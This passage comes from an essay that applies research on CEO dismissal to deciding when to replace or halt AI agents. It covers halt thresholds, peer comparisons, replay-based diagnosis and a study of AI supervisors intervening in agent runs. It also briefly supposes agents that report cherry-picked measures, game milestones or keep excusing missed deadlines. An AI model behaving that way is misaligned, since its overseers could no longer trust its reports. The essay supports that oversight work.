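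Firms differ widely around those averages. For the larger half of the S&P 500, Taylor's estimate of entrenchment was slightly below zero, which would mean that these boards fire a little too readily. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Information, Incentives, and CEO Replacement* (2019) notes that this result is not statistically significant, but presents a model that could explain it. In that model, the executive has private information about a project, and the board must pay her so generously to reveal an easy success that it may afterwards dismiss her more often than is efficient.

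Entrenchment may also have benefits that the 3% does not include. Taylor notes that shareholders might sensibly accept a friendly board to attract a talented executive, and the model does not include that earlier choice. People who expect a quick dismissal may avoid the job or take fewer risks once they have it. An AI agent does not have to be persuaded to take a job, so its overseer has no need to tolerate entrenchment for the sake of recruitment.

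### What later estimates dispute

Researchers disagree about how often boards fire executives, and Taylor's result depends on that rate. Jenter and Lewellen estimate that 4.4% to 6.4% of executives leave each year because of poor performance, depending on the method. If many of those departures were disguised dismissals, a model fitted to a 2% rate would overstate how reluctant boards are to fire executives. But some of those executives probably left voluntarily.

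*How Important are Dismissals in CEO Incentives?* (Remesal, 2018) also avoids sorting departures in advance but estimates a dismissal rate of only 1.2% a year. It puts the cost of replacing a CEO at 3.4% of assets, or 64 million dollars for the median firm, around half of Taylor's figure. In Remesal's model, boards use dismissal mainly to motivate executives. The threat can work even if boards rarely carry it out, so a low firing rate is weaker evidence of entrenchment. In small firms, more independent boards face higher replacement costs, which suggests to Remesal that the problem there may be a shortage of suitable successors.

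Lyman's *Reputation, Entrenchment, and Dynamic Managerial Incentives* combines learning about ability with incentive pay, using 42,513 yearly observations of North American firms. Lyman agrees with Taylor that the firing rate, 3% a year in this sample, is far too low. Entrenchment raises average pay by about 9%, because boards that rarely fire executives have to motivate them with money. Making boards more independent would help only a little, since the least independent boards act as if replacing an executive costs only about 15% more than the most independent boards do.

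Lyman also finds that boards learn slowly and still have roughly 40% of their initial uncertainty after 15 years. Slow learning is a good reason for patience, but mistakes are expensive. In the median firm, an executive at the 95th percentile of quality generates $155 million more a year than one at the 5th.

Being unprepared also makes replacement more expensive. *A Structural Estimation of the Cost of Suboptimal Matching in the CEO Labor Market* (Nickerson, 2013) finds that firms' earnings drop when they replace a chief executive, but that keeping a badly matched one also has a considerable cost that does not appear in the accounts. *Why Do Firms Often Not Have a CEO Succession Plan?* (Celentano and Mello, 2024) estimates that a succession plan reduces the financial cost of turnover by up to a third and makes the initial assessment of an internal successor 25% more accurate. The better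 information adds more to shareholder value than the savings do. Yet boards behave as if adopting a plan costs 4% of assets, although Celentano and Mello see no drop in profits when firms adopt one. They infer that the 4% mostly reflects personal burdens, such as unpaid effort and tension with the current executive.

The cost of removal is large in all of these models, but they differ on how much of it is entrenchment. Taylor's and Lyman's models apply more closely to an overseer, because in them the board dismisses in response to what it has learned. Remesal's explanation depends on a threat that may have no effect on an AI agent.

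An overseer can still be reluctant to remove an agent because she fears the consequences for herself. In *A Theory of Corporate Boards and Forced CEO Turnover*, a director who votes to fire the chief executive and loses the vote may suffer for it. An employee who proposes halting a manager's favourite agent could face the same risk. A company that runs hundreds of agents could check for such reluctance by comparing the replacement cost implied by its removal rate, worked out as in the example of the shop owners, with what replacements have actually cost.

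### Cheap successors that keep improving

Replacing an AI agent requires no severance or search firm, and its successor can start from its notes. If replacement cost the shop owner 500 dollars instead of 5,000, her threshold would rise from minus 100 to minus 10. She should then replace the agent after four weeks, even allowing for the value of waiting. A review at week 16 would remove about 45% of agents instead of 11%.

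The pool of successors is also improving much faster than any pool of executives. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of task models complete half the time, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, is doubling about every 3.6 months. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) measures how often AI agents do real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

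Better successors strengthen the case for eventually replacing a weak agent, but they can also be a reason to wait. Suppose that in week 16 the owner's estimate is minus 128, and she expects a new model in 12 weeks that will earn 100 dollars a week more than the benchmark. The successor available today would only match the benchmark.

| Expected result over 50 weeks, in dollars | Each replacement costs 5,000 | Each replacement costs 500 |
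|---|---|---|
| Keep the agent | −6,400 | −6,400 |
| Replace it now | −5,000 | −500 |
| Wait 12 weeks for the new model | −2,736 | 1,764 |
| Replace it now and again in 12 weeks | −6,200 | 2,800 |

A successor installed today would serve for only 12 weeks, until the new model arrives. The weak agent would lose an expected 1,536 dollars in that time, so she should replace it now only if the change costs less than that. If each replacement costs 500 dollars, she should replace the agent now and again in 12 weeks, but if each costs 5,000, she should keep it until the new model arrives.

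The owner should be careful about basing the figure of 100 dollars on METR's measure or the *Remote Labor Index*, since neither tests whether a model can run a shop at a profit. Running the new model through the same simulated weeks as the old one would give her a better estimate.

An owner may know less about a successor's values than about its ability. Suppose she estimates a 0.1% chance that the incumbent will cause a loss of 1 million dollars over the next 50 weeks, and a 0.5% chance for a model she has never used. Switching adds 4,000 dollars of expected loss. With the replacement price of 500 dollars, the total cost is 4,500 dollars, which lowers her threshold from minus 10 to minus 90. On these numbers, the agent with an estimate of minus 62 should stay.

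She can reduce that uncertainty by observing the successor before she needs it, for instance by letting it propose orders and prices that nobody carries out. Geelen and Hajda find that this kind of observation is why their boards promote from within. Without it, a board knows no more about an internal candidate than about an outsider, and has no reason to pay for one in advance. They also find that boards put less effort into evaluating successors when the chief executive is doing well, which leaves them exposed if the executive suddenly departs. An overseer with a profitable agent is tempted to do the same, but the agent's developer could withdraw the underlying model at short notice.

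### When the agent could cause grave harm

The removal threshold works for losses that build up week by week, but it is the wrong test for an agent that might empty the shop's bank account or leak customers' card details. Such an agent can have an excellent trading record until the day it does so.

Let p be the probability that the agent will cause the harm if it keeps running, L the loss if it does, and C the cost of halting it. Letting it run has an expected cost of pL, and halting it costs C. The owner should halt the agent when:

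pL > C, or p > C / L

If halting an agent costs 10,000 dollars and the loss it might cause is 1 million, a halt is justified at any probability of harm above 1%, even if the agent is probably harmless. At exactly 1%, 99 out of 100 halts would interrupt an agent that would have done no harm, and the 100 halts together would cost 1 million dollars, the same as the one loss they prevented. An owner who waited until the probability of harm reached 50% would risk an expected loss of 500,000 dollars to save 10,000.

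The rule assumes that a halt always prevents the harm. If a halt worked only half the time, the threshold would double to 2%. The probability and the cost must also cover the same period, so a one-day halt that costs 200 dollars is justified once the chance of harm on that day reaches 0.02%. The rule also treats a loss of 1 million dollars as a hundred times as bad as a loss of 10,000 dollars. If the larger loss would bankrupt the owner, or would fall on customers who never agreed to the risk, she should halt the agent at a lower probability.

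When the possible harm is grave, the owner has more reason to halt the agent than to keep it running for more evidence, because the first clear evidence may be the harm itself. She can restart a halted agent, but she may never recover the money or the card details. Keeping the newcomer for another month, by contrast, cost her an expected 440 dollars and was likely to produce informative results.

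Fairly weak evidence can be enough. If the owner starts with a 0.1% probability that the agent will cause the harm, that probability rises to 1% after an observation just over ten times as likely from an agent that will cause it as from one that won't. A 10% probability would call for a halt even if the agent's profits were excellent.

Profits play a small part in the calculation, because halting a good agent means losing what it would have earned. If an agent earns 100 dollars a week more than its replacement, a 50-week halt costs an extra 5,000 dollars, which raises the threshold from 1% to 1.5%.

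Entrenchment is more dangerous here than in the choice of a shopkeeper. If the owner overstated the cost of halting by as much as the average board in Taylor's paper overstates the cost of firing, she would treat that cost as about 45,000 dollars and not halt the agent until the probability of harm passed 4.5%. She can guard against this by working out the cost before the agent starts, when she has no earlier decision to defend.

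## Separating the agent's contribution from luck and circumstances

The calculations so far treat everything except ability as a single noise term with a standard deviation of 300 dollars a week. Some of that noise, such as a broken freezer, affects only the owner's shop. The rest, such as roadworks or a rise in wholesale prices, affects every shop on the street, so she can estimate it from her neighbours' results.

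### Comparing the shop with its neighbours

A week's result now has three parts:

result = ability + common conditions + chance

The original noise term combines common conditions, which affect the whole street, with chance, which affects one shop. Both average zero over a long run. Suppose their standard deviations are 240 and 180 dollars a week, respectively. Their variances, 57,600 and 32,400, add up to the noise term's variance of 90,000.

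Suppose also that nine neighbouring shops have managers who match the benchmark. Averaging their results cuts the standard deviation of their individual luck to 60 dollars. Subtracting that average from the agent's result removes the effect of the common conditions and leaves noise with a variance of 36,000, or a standard deviation of about 190 dollars. The owner therefore learns as much about the agent's ability from one week of relative results as from two and a half weeks of raw profit.

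Her agent averaged minus 200 dollars over its first four weeks. What she should conclude now depends on the neighbours.

| Neighbours' average result | Agent's relative result | Estimate of ability |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Unknown | −62 |
| −150 | −50 | −26 |
| 0 | −200 | −105 |

If the whole street had a bad month, the agent's performance looks close to the benchmark. If only her shop had a bad month, the estimate is below the basic removal threshold of minus 100, although the value of waiting would still justify another four-week trial.

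The comparison works only if the neighbours face the same conditions. Subtracting the result of a shop in another city, whose profits are equally noisy but unrelated to hers, would raise the standard deviation from 300 dollars to 424. Her shop may also share only part of the street's trouble. If it normally loses 50 cents for every dollar the neighbours lose, she should subtract only 75 dollars when they lose 150.

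Copies of the agent make a poor peer group because they all have the same ability, so subtracting their average removes what the owner wants to measure. She needs to compare her shop with shops run by different managers, or with its own record under an earlier manager. Boards seem to make the second comparison. They dismiss executives more readily when the predecessor had a strong record, and Minutti-Meza and colleagues find no sign that bias explains this.

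### Whether boards allow for bad times

An industry slump doesn't make an executive less able, so a board that allowed fully for shared conditions would dismiss no more executives in bad times than in good. Jenter and Kanaan (2015) tested this in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, using 3,365 departures at 3,042 firms between 1993 and 2009. They classed 875 of the departures as forced. When the industry's contribution to a firm's performance fell from the 90th percentile to the 10th, the probability of a forced departure doubled. Market-wide falls had a weaker effect. Boards seemed to allow somewhat for shared conditions, but not enough.

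Jenter and Kanaan estimated how strongly each firm's returns move with those of its peers, and counted only the remainder as the firm's own performance. They explain in *Internet Appendix to “CEO turnover and relative performance evaluation”* (2014) that they did not give each firm its own intercept, because that would count its average performance as luck. An owner who fits a similar line to the results of a shop run by an agent should also avoid counting the shop's average performance as luck. Otherwise, if the agent trails neighbouring shops by 60 dollars every week, she will blame the location for the shortfall.

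Industry conditions mattered a great deal for executives who trailed their peers, but little for those who beat them. Boards may simply be blaming executives for bad luck. But a downturn may also test skills that a boom leaves hidden, or require different ones. In an industry with few firms, an executive's own decisions may even have caused the peers' losses.

Some evidence supports the idea that downturns call for different skills. *Adapt or Perish* (Guay, Taylor and Xiao, 2014) studied executives who had been in office for at least three years. Dismissals rose after shocks to an industry's competition, investment or exposure to world markets, and boards then gave more weight to current results and less to earlier ones. When a shock and poor results made dismissal likely but the board kept the executive, the firm's operating performance later fell. Some dismissals in bad times may therefore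 be sound. Likewise, an agent that sets good prices in a calm market may do badly when wholesale prices change every week, and so trail neighbours who can cope.

In *Robust Models of CEO Turnover* (2018), Fee, Hadlock and colleagues find that turnover responds reliably to a firm's performance relative to its industry, but that the evidence for an effect of industry performance is "weak and fragile". They explain in *Luck and CEO Turnover* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015) that the industry effect appears only with certain modelling choices, such as relying on press accounts of departures and giving extreme returns too much weight.

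Fee, Hadlock and colleagues (2015), an earlier draft of the paper, explains that reporters may be more likely to call a departure forced when the firm is doing badly. Press accounts could therefore show forced departures clustering in slumps even if boards behaved the same way throughout. A company's incident log could have a similar bias if staff look for agent errors only after a losing week.

The choice of peers may account for part of the disagreement. In *Product Market Peers and Relative Performance Evaluation*, Jayaraman, Milbourn and colleagues (2021) chose peers with similar products. They found that boards removed part of the shared shocks from their assessments on average, and all of them when a firm had many such peers. More peers also help in the shop example, where subtracting one neighbour's result reduces the noise from 300 dollars to 255, and subtracting the average of nine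 reduces it to 190.

### Zero and other convenient benchmarks

A board should learn almost nothing about its executive from whether a return lands just above or just below zero, though it might learn something from an industry slump. Raphael Flepp compared returns just above and just below zero in about 28,000 firm-years between 1993 and 2018 and described the results in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Uninformative Performance Signals and Forced CEO Turnover* (2021). Executives with barely positive returns were 1.9 percentage points less likely to lose their jobs than those with barely negative ones, a reduction of about half.

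Flepp found a similar gap between firms that just beat the S&P 500 index and firms that just missed it. Over the period, boards paid less attention to the zero line and more to the index, which is a better benchmark, but they still treated a trivial difference as important. A shop owner could easily make the same mistake about breaking even. Under the updating rule, her estimate after a first-week profit of 5 dollars should be only one dollar higher than after a first-week loss of 5 dollars.

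Directors also judge executives against whichever other firms they happen to know. *Interlocked Benchmarking* (Chen, Duchin and Fich, 2025) studies directors who sit on several boards. American law forbids them to serve competing firms, so their other companies are usually poor comparisons. Even so, a one-standard-deviation rise in the share of a firm's directors for whom it was the worst performer among the companies they served raised the yearly chance that its executive was forced out by 0.79 to 0.94 percentage points, from a base of 2.5%.

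Those dismissals turned out badly. When a firm that ranked last for at least half of its independent directors dismissed an executive, its return on assets then grew 2.5 percentage points less than at similar firms that kept their executives. Firms that dismissed executives but didn't rank last in this way had no comparable drop. An overseer who runs a shop agent and a coding agent might likewise judge one against the other, although their results have almost nothing in common.

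### Volatility that reveals ability and volatility that hides it

More variable results can speed up or slow down learning about ability, depending on whether the extra variation comes from differences in ability or from noise. Bushman, Dai and Wang (2009), in *Risk and CEO Turnover*, show this with a model in which output is the sum of talent, effort and a random shock. As in the updating rule, the weight on a result depends on how much ability varies compared with the noise. For the shop's first week, that weight is 10%. If agents differed more in ability, with a standard deviation of 200 dollars instead of 100, it would rise to 31%. If the noise doubled to 600 dollars instead, weekly profits would also vary more, but the weight would fall to under 3%.

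Bushman and his co-authors tested the idea by separating share price volatility into firm-specific and market-wide parts. They assumed that firm-specific movements mostly reflect news about the executive's talent and that market-wide movements do not. As they predicted, executive turnover was higher and responded more to performance at firms with more firm-specific volatility, and was lower and less responsive where more of the volatility came from the market.

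The assumption is imperfect even for executives, because a warehouse fire is also specific to one firm. It is weaker for AI agents, whose choices vary partly by chance, as the *CEO-Bench* runs showed. A large loss that clearly came from the agent's own order may therefore be bad luck, in that the order was one of the worse ones it might have placed. The owner can check this by giving the agent the same decision several more times.

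### Pressure from people who see only the result

An overseer who correctly separates luck from ability may still have to answer to people who do not. *Governance and CEO Turnover* (Fisman, Khurana and colleagues, 2014) models a board in this position. Profit depends on the executive's quality, the firm's own characteristics and luck. The board can tell these apart, but shareholders mistake luck for quality. Directors suffer personally if they fire the executive, and also if they defy the shareholders.

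Suppose the shop's owner would remove an agent whose ability was below minus 100 dollars a week, and luck adds or subtracts 200 dollars. Her business partner sees only the profit, and wants the agent removed if it makes a loss and kept if it doesn't. Defying the partner is as unpleasant to her as losing 60 dollars a week. She will still remove any agent below minus 160 and keep any agent above minus 40, but luck now decides the cases in between. She removes an agent at minus 60 if it is unlucky and keeps an agent at minus 140 if it is lucky, although without the partner she would have done the opposite.

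Fisman and colleagues therefore distinguish between protecting an executive from the board and protecting the board from shareholders. The table compares well-protected firms with less protected ones under each view and gives the findings.

| At well-protected firms | If protection shields weak executives | If protection shields boards from misguided shareholders | Dismissals, 1994–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
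| Results before a dismissal | Worse | Better | Better |
| Improvement after a dismissal | Larger | Larger | Larger |
| Later results of executives who stay | Worse | Better | Relatively better among those most at risk |

The data cover 1,304 departures from large and mid-sized American firms. Fisman and colleagues measured protection by counting how many of 24 anti-takeover provisions each firm had, many of which limit shareholders' power to call meetings or vote out directors. At firms with about 2.7 more provisions, the change in return on assets leading up to a dismissal was 0.27 points better, and the improvement over the following two years was more than 0.3 points larger.

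The evidence on executives who stayed is less clear. Protection had no clear link to their later results overall. The link was more favourable among executives whose public record put them at high risk, but this difference was significant only at the 10% level. With a narrower index of six provisions, protection had a negative effect among other executives, and the benefit for the high-risk group did little more than offset it. The definition of a firing is also loose, since it includes anyone who left before age 60, other than by death, and did not reappear in the data as another firm's chief executive.

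Fisman and colleagues do not claim that protection is good for firms overall. They cite several studies that link anti-takeover provisions to lower share returns and profits. They also cite studies, including one that used changes in state takeover laws, which suggest that the provisions cause the harm. Protection may improve firing decisions and still harm firms by making it easier for executives to waste money or collect pay for good luck.

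In the model, outside pressure helps when shareholders judge quality accurately, because a board that has to listen to them will fire every below-average executive, including friends it would otherwise spare. An overseer who is attached to her agent may need similar pressure. A company can partly protect its overseers from colleagues who see only the losses, but it should also show those colleagues the relative results so that any pressure they apply is better informed.

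### How people judge machines

Fisman and colleagues attribute the shareholders' error partly to the well-known tendency to explain an outcome by the person involved rather than the situation. People may be even less forgiving of machines. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which participants watched an algorithm make forecasts, a person make them, both or neither. Participants then chose whose future forecasts would determine their payment. Those who had seen the algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the person. They lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

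Other experiments found the opposite preference. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm Appreciation* that people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The findings are compatible if people expect a lot from algorithms at first but quickly lose confidence in them after an error. Overseers would then trust a new shop agent too much on opening day and too little after its first bad week.

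In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. An owner who can change a few of the agent's prices may therefore be more patient with it. But her changes will make its results harder to interpret unless she records the prices the agent would have set.

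These experiments used forecasting algorithms, and people may react differently to agents that act over many weeks. An overseer may also be justified in judging an agent more harshly than a person, because a person will usually remember a serious mistake, while an unchanged agent may repeat it in every copy. She should judge an error according to how likely the agent is to repeat it, which she can often measure.

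### Replaying a failure

If the owner saves the complete state of the shop's software each Monday, she can later run the same agent, or a different one, from that point. If the same agent usually does well when restarted, its original loss was mostly bad luck. If every competent agent loses money from that point, the circumstances were probably to blame. If the agent keeps losing money where others do not, the most likely explanation is a fault in the agent.

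In a simulator, she could replay the bad month 20 times with her agent and 20 times with a possible successor. If each replay redrew the shop's own luck, the standard deviation of the difference between their average results would be about 28 dollars a week. But the comparison would apply only to that month's conditions, and an agent that copes badly with roadworks might still be the better of the two in an ordinary month.

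*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used replay to test how well AI models diagnose other AI agents' failures. The agents worked in the simulated back office of an online retailer, where they issued refunds, handled product recalls and corrected stock records. In the first stage, 124 attempts ended in a clear failure, and the same agent then retried the task twice from the beginning. Only 78 of those failures recurred in at least one retry. The other 46, more than a third, looked more like bad luck than a consistent fault.

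After further checks, Canale and Soulis kept 62 failures from which the agent rarely recovered by itself. For each one, they showed a diagnosing model the full record, told it that the run had failed, and asked it to change one action at one step. The software restored the exact state before that step and carried out the new action, and the original agent then continued alone. They did this five times. They also made five runs from the same point with the agent's original action, and subtracted the success rate of these runs from that of the runs with the changed action.

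Like the neighbouring shops, the second set of runs shows what would have happened anyway. Restarting from a random step without changing anything succeeded 27.7% of the time, and a careless evaluator would have credited those successes to the diagnosis. The highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 40 to 63. The differences among the 13 models were too small to establish a ranking, and there were five failures that no model repaired.

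An overseer should test a diagnosis before acting on it, because a wrong one can make results worse. In one case, an agent had calculated a customer's compensation but sent an incomplete email. Nine of the 13 models replaced the email, which raised the success rate from one run in five to at least four in five. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund one step earlier, and the success rate fell from three runs in five to none.

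Fixing a run at one step does not show that the problem began there. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, an overseer can fix the run at either step. She would need to look further back to learn why the agent skipped the policy. The study covered only honest mistakes, so she would need to look further still to find a motive.

### Stepping in during a run

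Canale and Soulis also tested supervisors that watched a run without knowing how it would end. They mixed the 62 failures with 25 runs that were on track to succeed. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor could let the action proceed or replace it, but could intervene only once per run. Each intervention carried a 5-point penalty.

Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best net score, at 29.1 points, followed closely by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, at 27.5. The supervisors intervened in nearly all the failing runs. They each raised between one and eight false alarms in the 25 sound runs. These did little damage because the agent usually finished the task anyway, but in a real shop, an unnecessary refund or cancelled order could do much more damage.

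A model that explains failures well may not be as good at preventing them. On the same 62 failures, GPT-6.1 Sol improved the success rate by 45.2 points when it diagnosed them afterwards, but by only 30.6 points when it supervised live. As a live supervisor, it tended to step in early and make the agent read a document, but the agent could still repeat its mistake later. The other three models that took both tests showed no clear gap. An overseer should therefore test supervisors on live runs instead of choosing the one that writes the best explanations.

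The results come from one simulated business, and a single small model produced 41 of the 62 failures. Stronger agents may fail in ways that are harder to repair. Canale and Soulis could not test this because a model that passed 92% of its tasks produced no failures consistent enough to use.

### When the outside world has moved on

ReplayRCA's retailer is deterministic, so the same actions always produce the same responses, and the software checks that every recorded observation recurs exactly before it changes anything. In a real shop, the same actions may not produce the same responses. The owner can restore her stock records and the agent's notes, but she cannot take back an email, bring back a customer who has gone elsewhere or reopen a supplier's expired offer.

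Replay works best for errors that depend only on information the owner has saved. If the agent ordered the same goods twice, she can give it the same records and see whether it does so again. If it set its prices too high, she also needs to know how many customers would have come at a lower price. The shop's records don't contain that number, and a simulator can only estimate it.

The agent may also have changed. Canale and Soulis warn that developers can alter models they offer over the internet, while a user can keep a fixed copy of an open-weight model. The owner should record the model version, instructions, tools and notes along with the shop's data, and replay a failure soon after it happens. If the developer replaces the model first, the replay will show how the new model handles the problem, but not whether the original loss was bad luck.

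The neighbours' results are often better evidence than a replay for questions about customers and suppliers, because they come from the same weeks in the same street. She could also split her products randomly into two halves and have the agent price one half while another manager prices the other during the same week. Both would face the same roadworks and customers, although a discount on one half might draw sales away from the other.

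## Strategies that lose at first and pay later

Neighbours' results and replays can show the owner whether her agent caused a loss, but not whether the loss was worth taking. An agent whose strategy is to profit later causes its early losses on purpose. The updating rule doesn't cover such an agent, because it assumes that ability either stays constant or drifts randomly, and a planned turn from loss to profit is neither.

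Suppose two agents each lose 200 dollars a week for 12 weeks. One is weak and will keep losing that much. The other has cut prices to win regular customers, and will earn 150 dollars a week from week 13 to week 50. Over the 50 weeks, the weak agent would lose 10,000 dollars and the one that cut prices would make a net profit of 3,300 dollars.

The two agents' accounts look the same until week 13, so each loss before then has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives the owner no evidence about which agent she has. Her estimate of the agent's ability still keeps falling and reaches the removal threshold in week 9. If she followed the updating rule, she would remove the late-paying agent four weeks before its first profit.

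### What waiting costs

Suppose the owner reviews the agent at the end of week four and can replace it, for free, with a manager who breaks even. Waiting until the end of week 12 will cost her another 1,600 dollars. If the strategy is sound, she will then make 5,700 dollars over the last 38 weeks. If it is not, she will bring in the manager at that point. Let q be the probability that the strategy is sound. Waiting pays when:

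5,700q > 1,600, or q > 0.28

In the earlier examples, waiting was valuable because the results would change the owner's estimate. Here the next eight results can't help her tell the two agents apart, so she is paying 1,600 dollars just to reach the date when their results start to differ.

The probability she needs depends on when she asks, because money already lost is gone whatever she decides.

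| Date of the decision | Losses still to come before week 13 | Probability needed to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Opening day | 2,400 dollars | 42% |
| End of week 4 | 1,600 dollars | 28% |
| End of week 8 | 800 dollars | 14% |

These figures assume that she will recognise a weak agent as soon as week 12 ends. If noisy results meant she needed four more weeks to be sure, the figure at week four would rise from 28% to 37%. If replacing the agent cost 5,000 dollars, it would fall to 15%, because a sound agent would save her that expense.

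### Milestones

The owner can judge the strategy sooner if she finds evidence other than profit, such as a milestone. A milestone is an intermediate result, named in advance, that is more likely if the strategy is sound. For example, the agent might predict on opening day that by the end of week four, 40% of its customers will be repeat customers. If an agent with a sound strategy would reach that figure 80% of the time and a weak agent 20% of the time, reaching it gives a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of the sound strategy.

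If the owner starts with a 10% probability that the strategy is sound, she should replace the agent at week four unless it has reached the milestone. Reaching it raises the odds that the strategy is sound from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%, which is high enough to keep the agent. Missing it lowers the probability to below 3%.

The 31% is just above the 28% she needs, so keeping the agent is worth only 154 dollars to her on average. A second, independent milestone of the same quality at week eight would raise that to 295 dollars. If the agent reached both milestones, the probability would rise to 64%. If it reached the first but missed the second, the probability would fall back to 10%, below the 14% she would need by then, so she could stop before losing the last 800 dollars.

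Milestones also make more plans worth starting. Without one, a plan is worth starting only if the owner thinks it has at least a 42% chance of being good. A single milestone at week four lowers that threshold to 31%, because she can abandon most of the bad plans then.

A milestone is informative only if a weak agent would probably miss it. The total number of customers would be a poor choice here, since low prices attract customers no matter who sets them. Repeat customers are better evidence, and repeat customers who also buy goods at full price are better still. The agent should not be able to reach the target with a trick, such as sending coupons to everyone who has bought before, and the owner should take the figure from the till's records instead of the agent's report. The milestone also has to come early, because one in week 11 could save her only one week's loss.

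An overseer should choose the measure she will judge the agent by before the results arrive. Suppose the agent tracks ten independent measures, each of which looks good 20% of the time under a weak strategy and 80% under a sound one. If the agent can pick which measure to report afterwards, a weak strategy will give it at least one good result 89% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a good result then falls from 4 to about 1.1, so a 10% probability that the strategy is sound rises only to 11%.

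Otherwise, an agent could keep promising success indefinitely. Suppose week 12 passes without a profit and the agent says it needs eight more weeks. If the owner again counts on 38 good weeks after that, she will weigh the same 1,600-dollar loss against the same 5,700-dollar gain. If she still believes the 31% estimate, she will agree, and she will agree again in week 20. She could lose 10,400 dollars a year this way, even though each decision looked reasonable when she made it.

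The owner is wrong to treat the missed date as uninformative. If nine in ten sound strategies turn a profit by the date their agents give, and weak agents' strategies never do, missing the date cuts the probability that the strategy is sound from 31% to about 4%. So the owner should ask for a date after which the agent would accept that its plan had failed, and turn down any plan that lacks one. She should give little weight to a persuasive explanation of the delay, since language models write such explanations easily.

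### Why an employer might tolerate early failure

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) shows why allowing only conventional plans can be a poor policy, even though it would let an owner avoid the whole problem. In its model, an agent works for two periods and either succeeds or fails in each. A conventional method has a known chance of success, c. A new method has an unknown chance, with an average of n, which is lower than c. One success with the new method raises its expected chance to s, which is higher than c.

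The agent can try the new method once, stay with it after a success and return to the old one after a failure. That yields n + ns + (1 − n)c successes on average, while the old method used twice yields 2c. Trying the new method is better when:

n > c / (1 + s − c)

Suppose the conventional method works half the time. Half of all new methods work 80% of the time and the rest only 10%, so n, the chance that a new method works the first time, is 45%, and s, the chance that it works again after a first success, is 72%. By the formula, a new method is worth trying if n is at least 41%, so this one is worth trying although it will probably fail the first time. Trying it lowers the expected number of successes by 0.05 in the first period and raises it by 0.10 in the second.

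Manso points out that the case for experimenting is stronger when a whole team can use the discovery. If one of ten shops ran the trial and all ten switched after a success, giving up the same 0.05 would yield one extra success on average. Copies of an AI agent are well placed to share such discoveries.

The employer in the model can't see which method the agent uses, or whether the agent is working at all, so it has to use pay to encourage the trial. Rewarding success in the first period would backfire, because the conventional method is more likely to produce it. The best contract pays nothing for an early success alone and rewards success in the second period. An agent who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who does the reverse. With constant ability, the owner's updating rule would give the same estimate for both records.

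The employer should pay most for the record with the highest likelihood ratio, meaning the one that most strongly suggests the agent tried the new method. In the example above, two successes in a row are 1.3 times as likely from someone who tries the new method as from someone who doesn't, while an early failure is only 1.1 times as likely, so the employer should pay for two successes. But suppose the conventional method works 80% of the time, and the new one has a 70% chance of always working and a 30% chance of never working. An early failure is now 1.5 times as likely from someone who tries the new method, and two successes are only 1.09 times as likely. If the agent would otherwise prefer the old method, the best contract pays a bonus for early failure. It also has to pay for later success, or the agent could collect the bonus by doing nothing.

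In this model, the threat of dismissal discourages shirking, but it also pushes the agent towards the conventional method, which is less likely to fail early. Where the second effect is stronger, the employer does best to promise to keep some people it will later wish it could fire. A series of short contracts doesn't work as well, because the employer has to commit in advance to rewards that come late. Manso therefore sees a possible use for entrenchment, golden parachutes (payments to executives who lose their jobs) and other arrangements that critics of executive pay dislike.

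Bank of America tried something similar when it tested new products in 25 branches and gave the team running the tests a target failure rate of 30%. Only 10% of the experiments failed in the first year. The team's leader explained that too many failures would have lost the team acceptance within the bank, so it evidently still feared failing despite having permission to fail.

Only part of this applies to an AI agent. The calculation of whether a new method is worth trying doesn't depend on wages, so it applies to any overseer who can absorb an early failure. An agent running a shop earns no salary, and the contract matters only if the agent's choices respond to what it expects to happen to it afterwards.

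### The lemonade stand

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the theory in laboratory experiments with 379 participants. In the main task, each participant ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing the location, the price, and the lemonade's recipe and colour. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a strategy for the business district that worked fairly well, and mentioned never having tried anywhere else. The school was the best location, but it needed a quite different product. To earn as much there as the recommended strategy earned in the business district, participants had to make large changes to at least two other choices.

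The first three schemes in the table differ only in pay. The last two add a rule that the game ends after round ten if profits so far are below 800 francs, the experiment's currency.

| Pay scheme | Share of first ten rounds spent away from the business district | Share who finished at the school |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Half of profits from the last ten rounds | 82% | 80% |
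| Same, with possible removal after round ten | 47% | 45% |
| Same, with possible removal and 250 francs if removed | 59% | 65% |

People paid a share of only the later profits explored the most and made the most money, averaging 111 francs a round, compared with 102 for those on a fixed wage and 96 for those paid a share of all profits. The fixed wage also let people fail without losing pay, but it gave them less reason to be careful. Only 55% of the fixed-wage group kept good records of what they had tried, compared with 82% of those paid from later profits.

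The threat of removal eliminated the benefit of forgiving poor early results. Ederer and Manso note that this depends on where they set the threshold, because people could earn more than 800 francs by staying in the business district. The benefit of the 250-franc payment is less certain. The last column excludes people removed under the rule, who made up 18% of one group and 27% of the other. When Ederer and Manso counted everyone's location after the first ten rounds, the threat still reduced the share at the school, but the payment made no statistically significant difference.

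An overseer can run a version of this experiment on her own agent. She could put it in the same simulated shop many times, tell it in half of the runs that she will replace it if it loses money in the first month, and compare the plans it chooses. If the warning makes no difference, she can set a strict early review without distorting the agent's behaviour, though she may still replace an agent whose strategy is sound.

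### How the threat of removal favours quick returns

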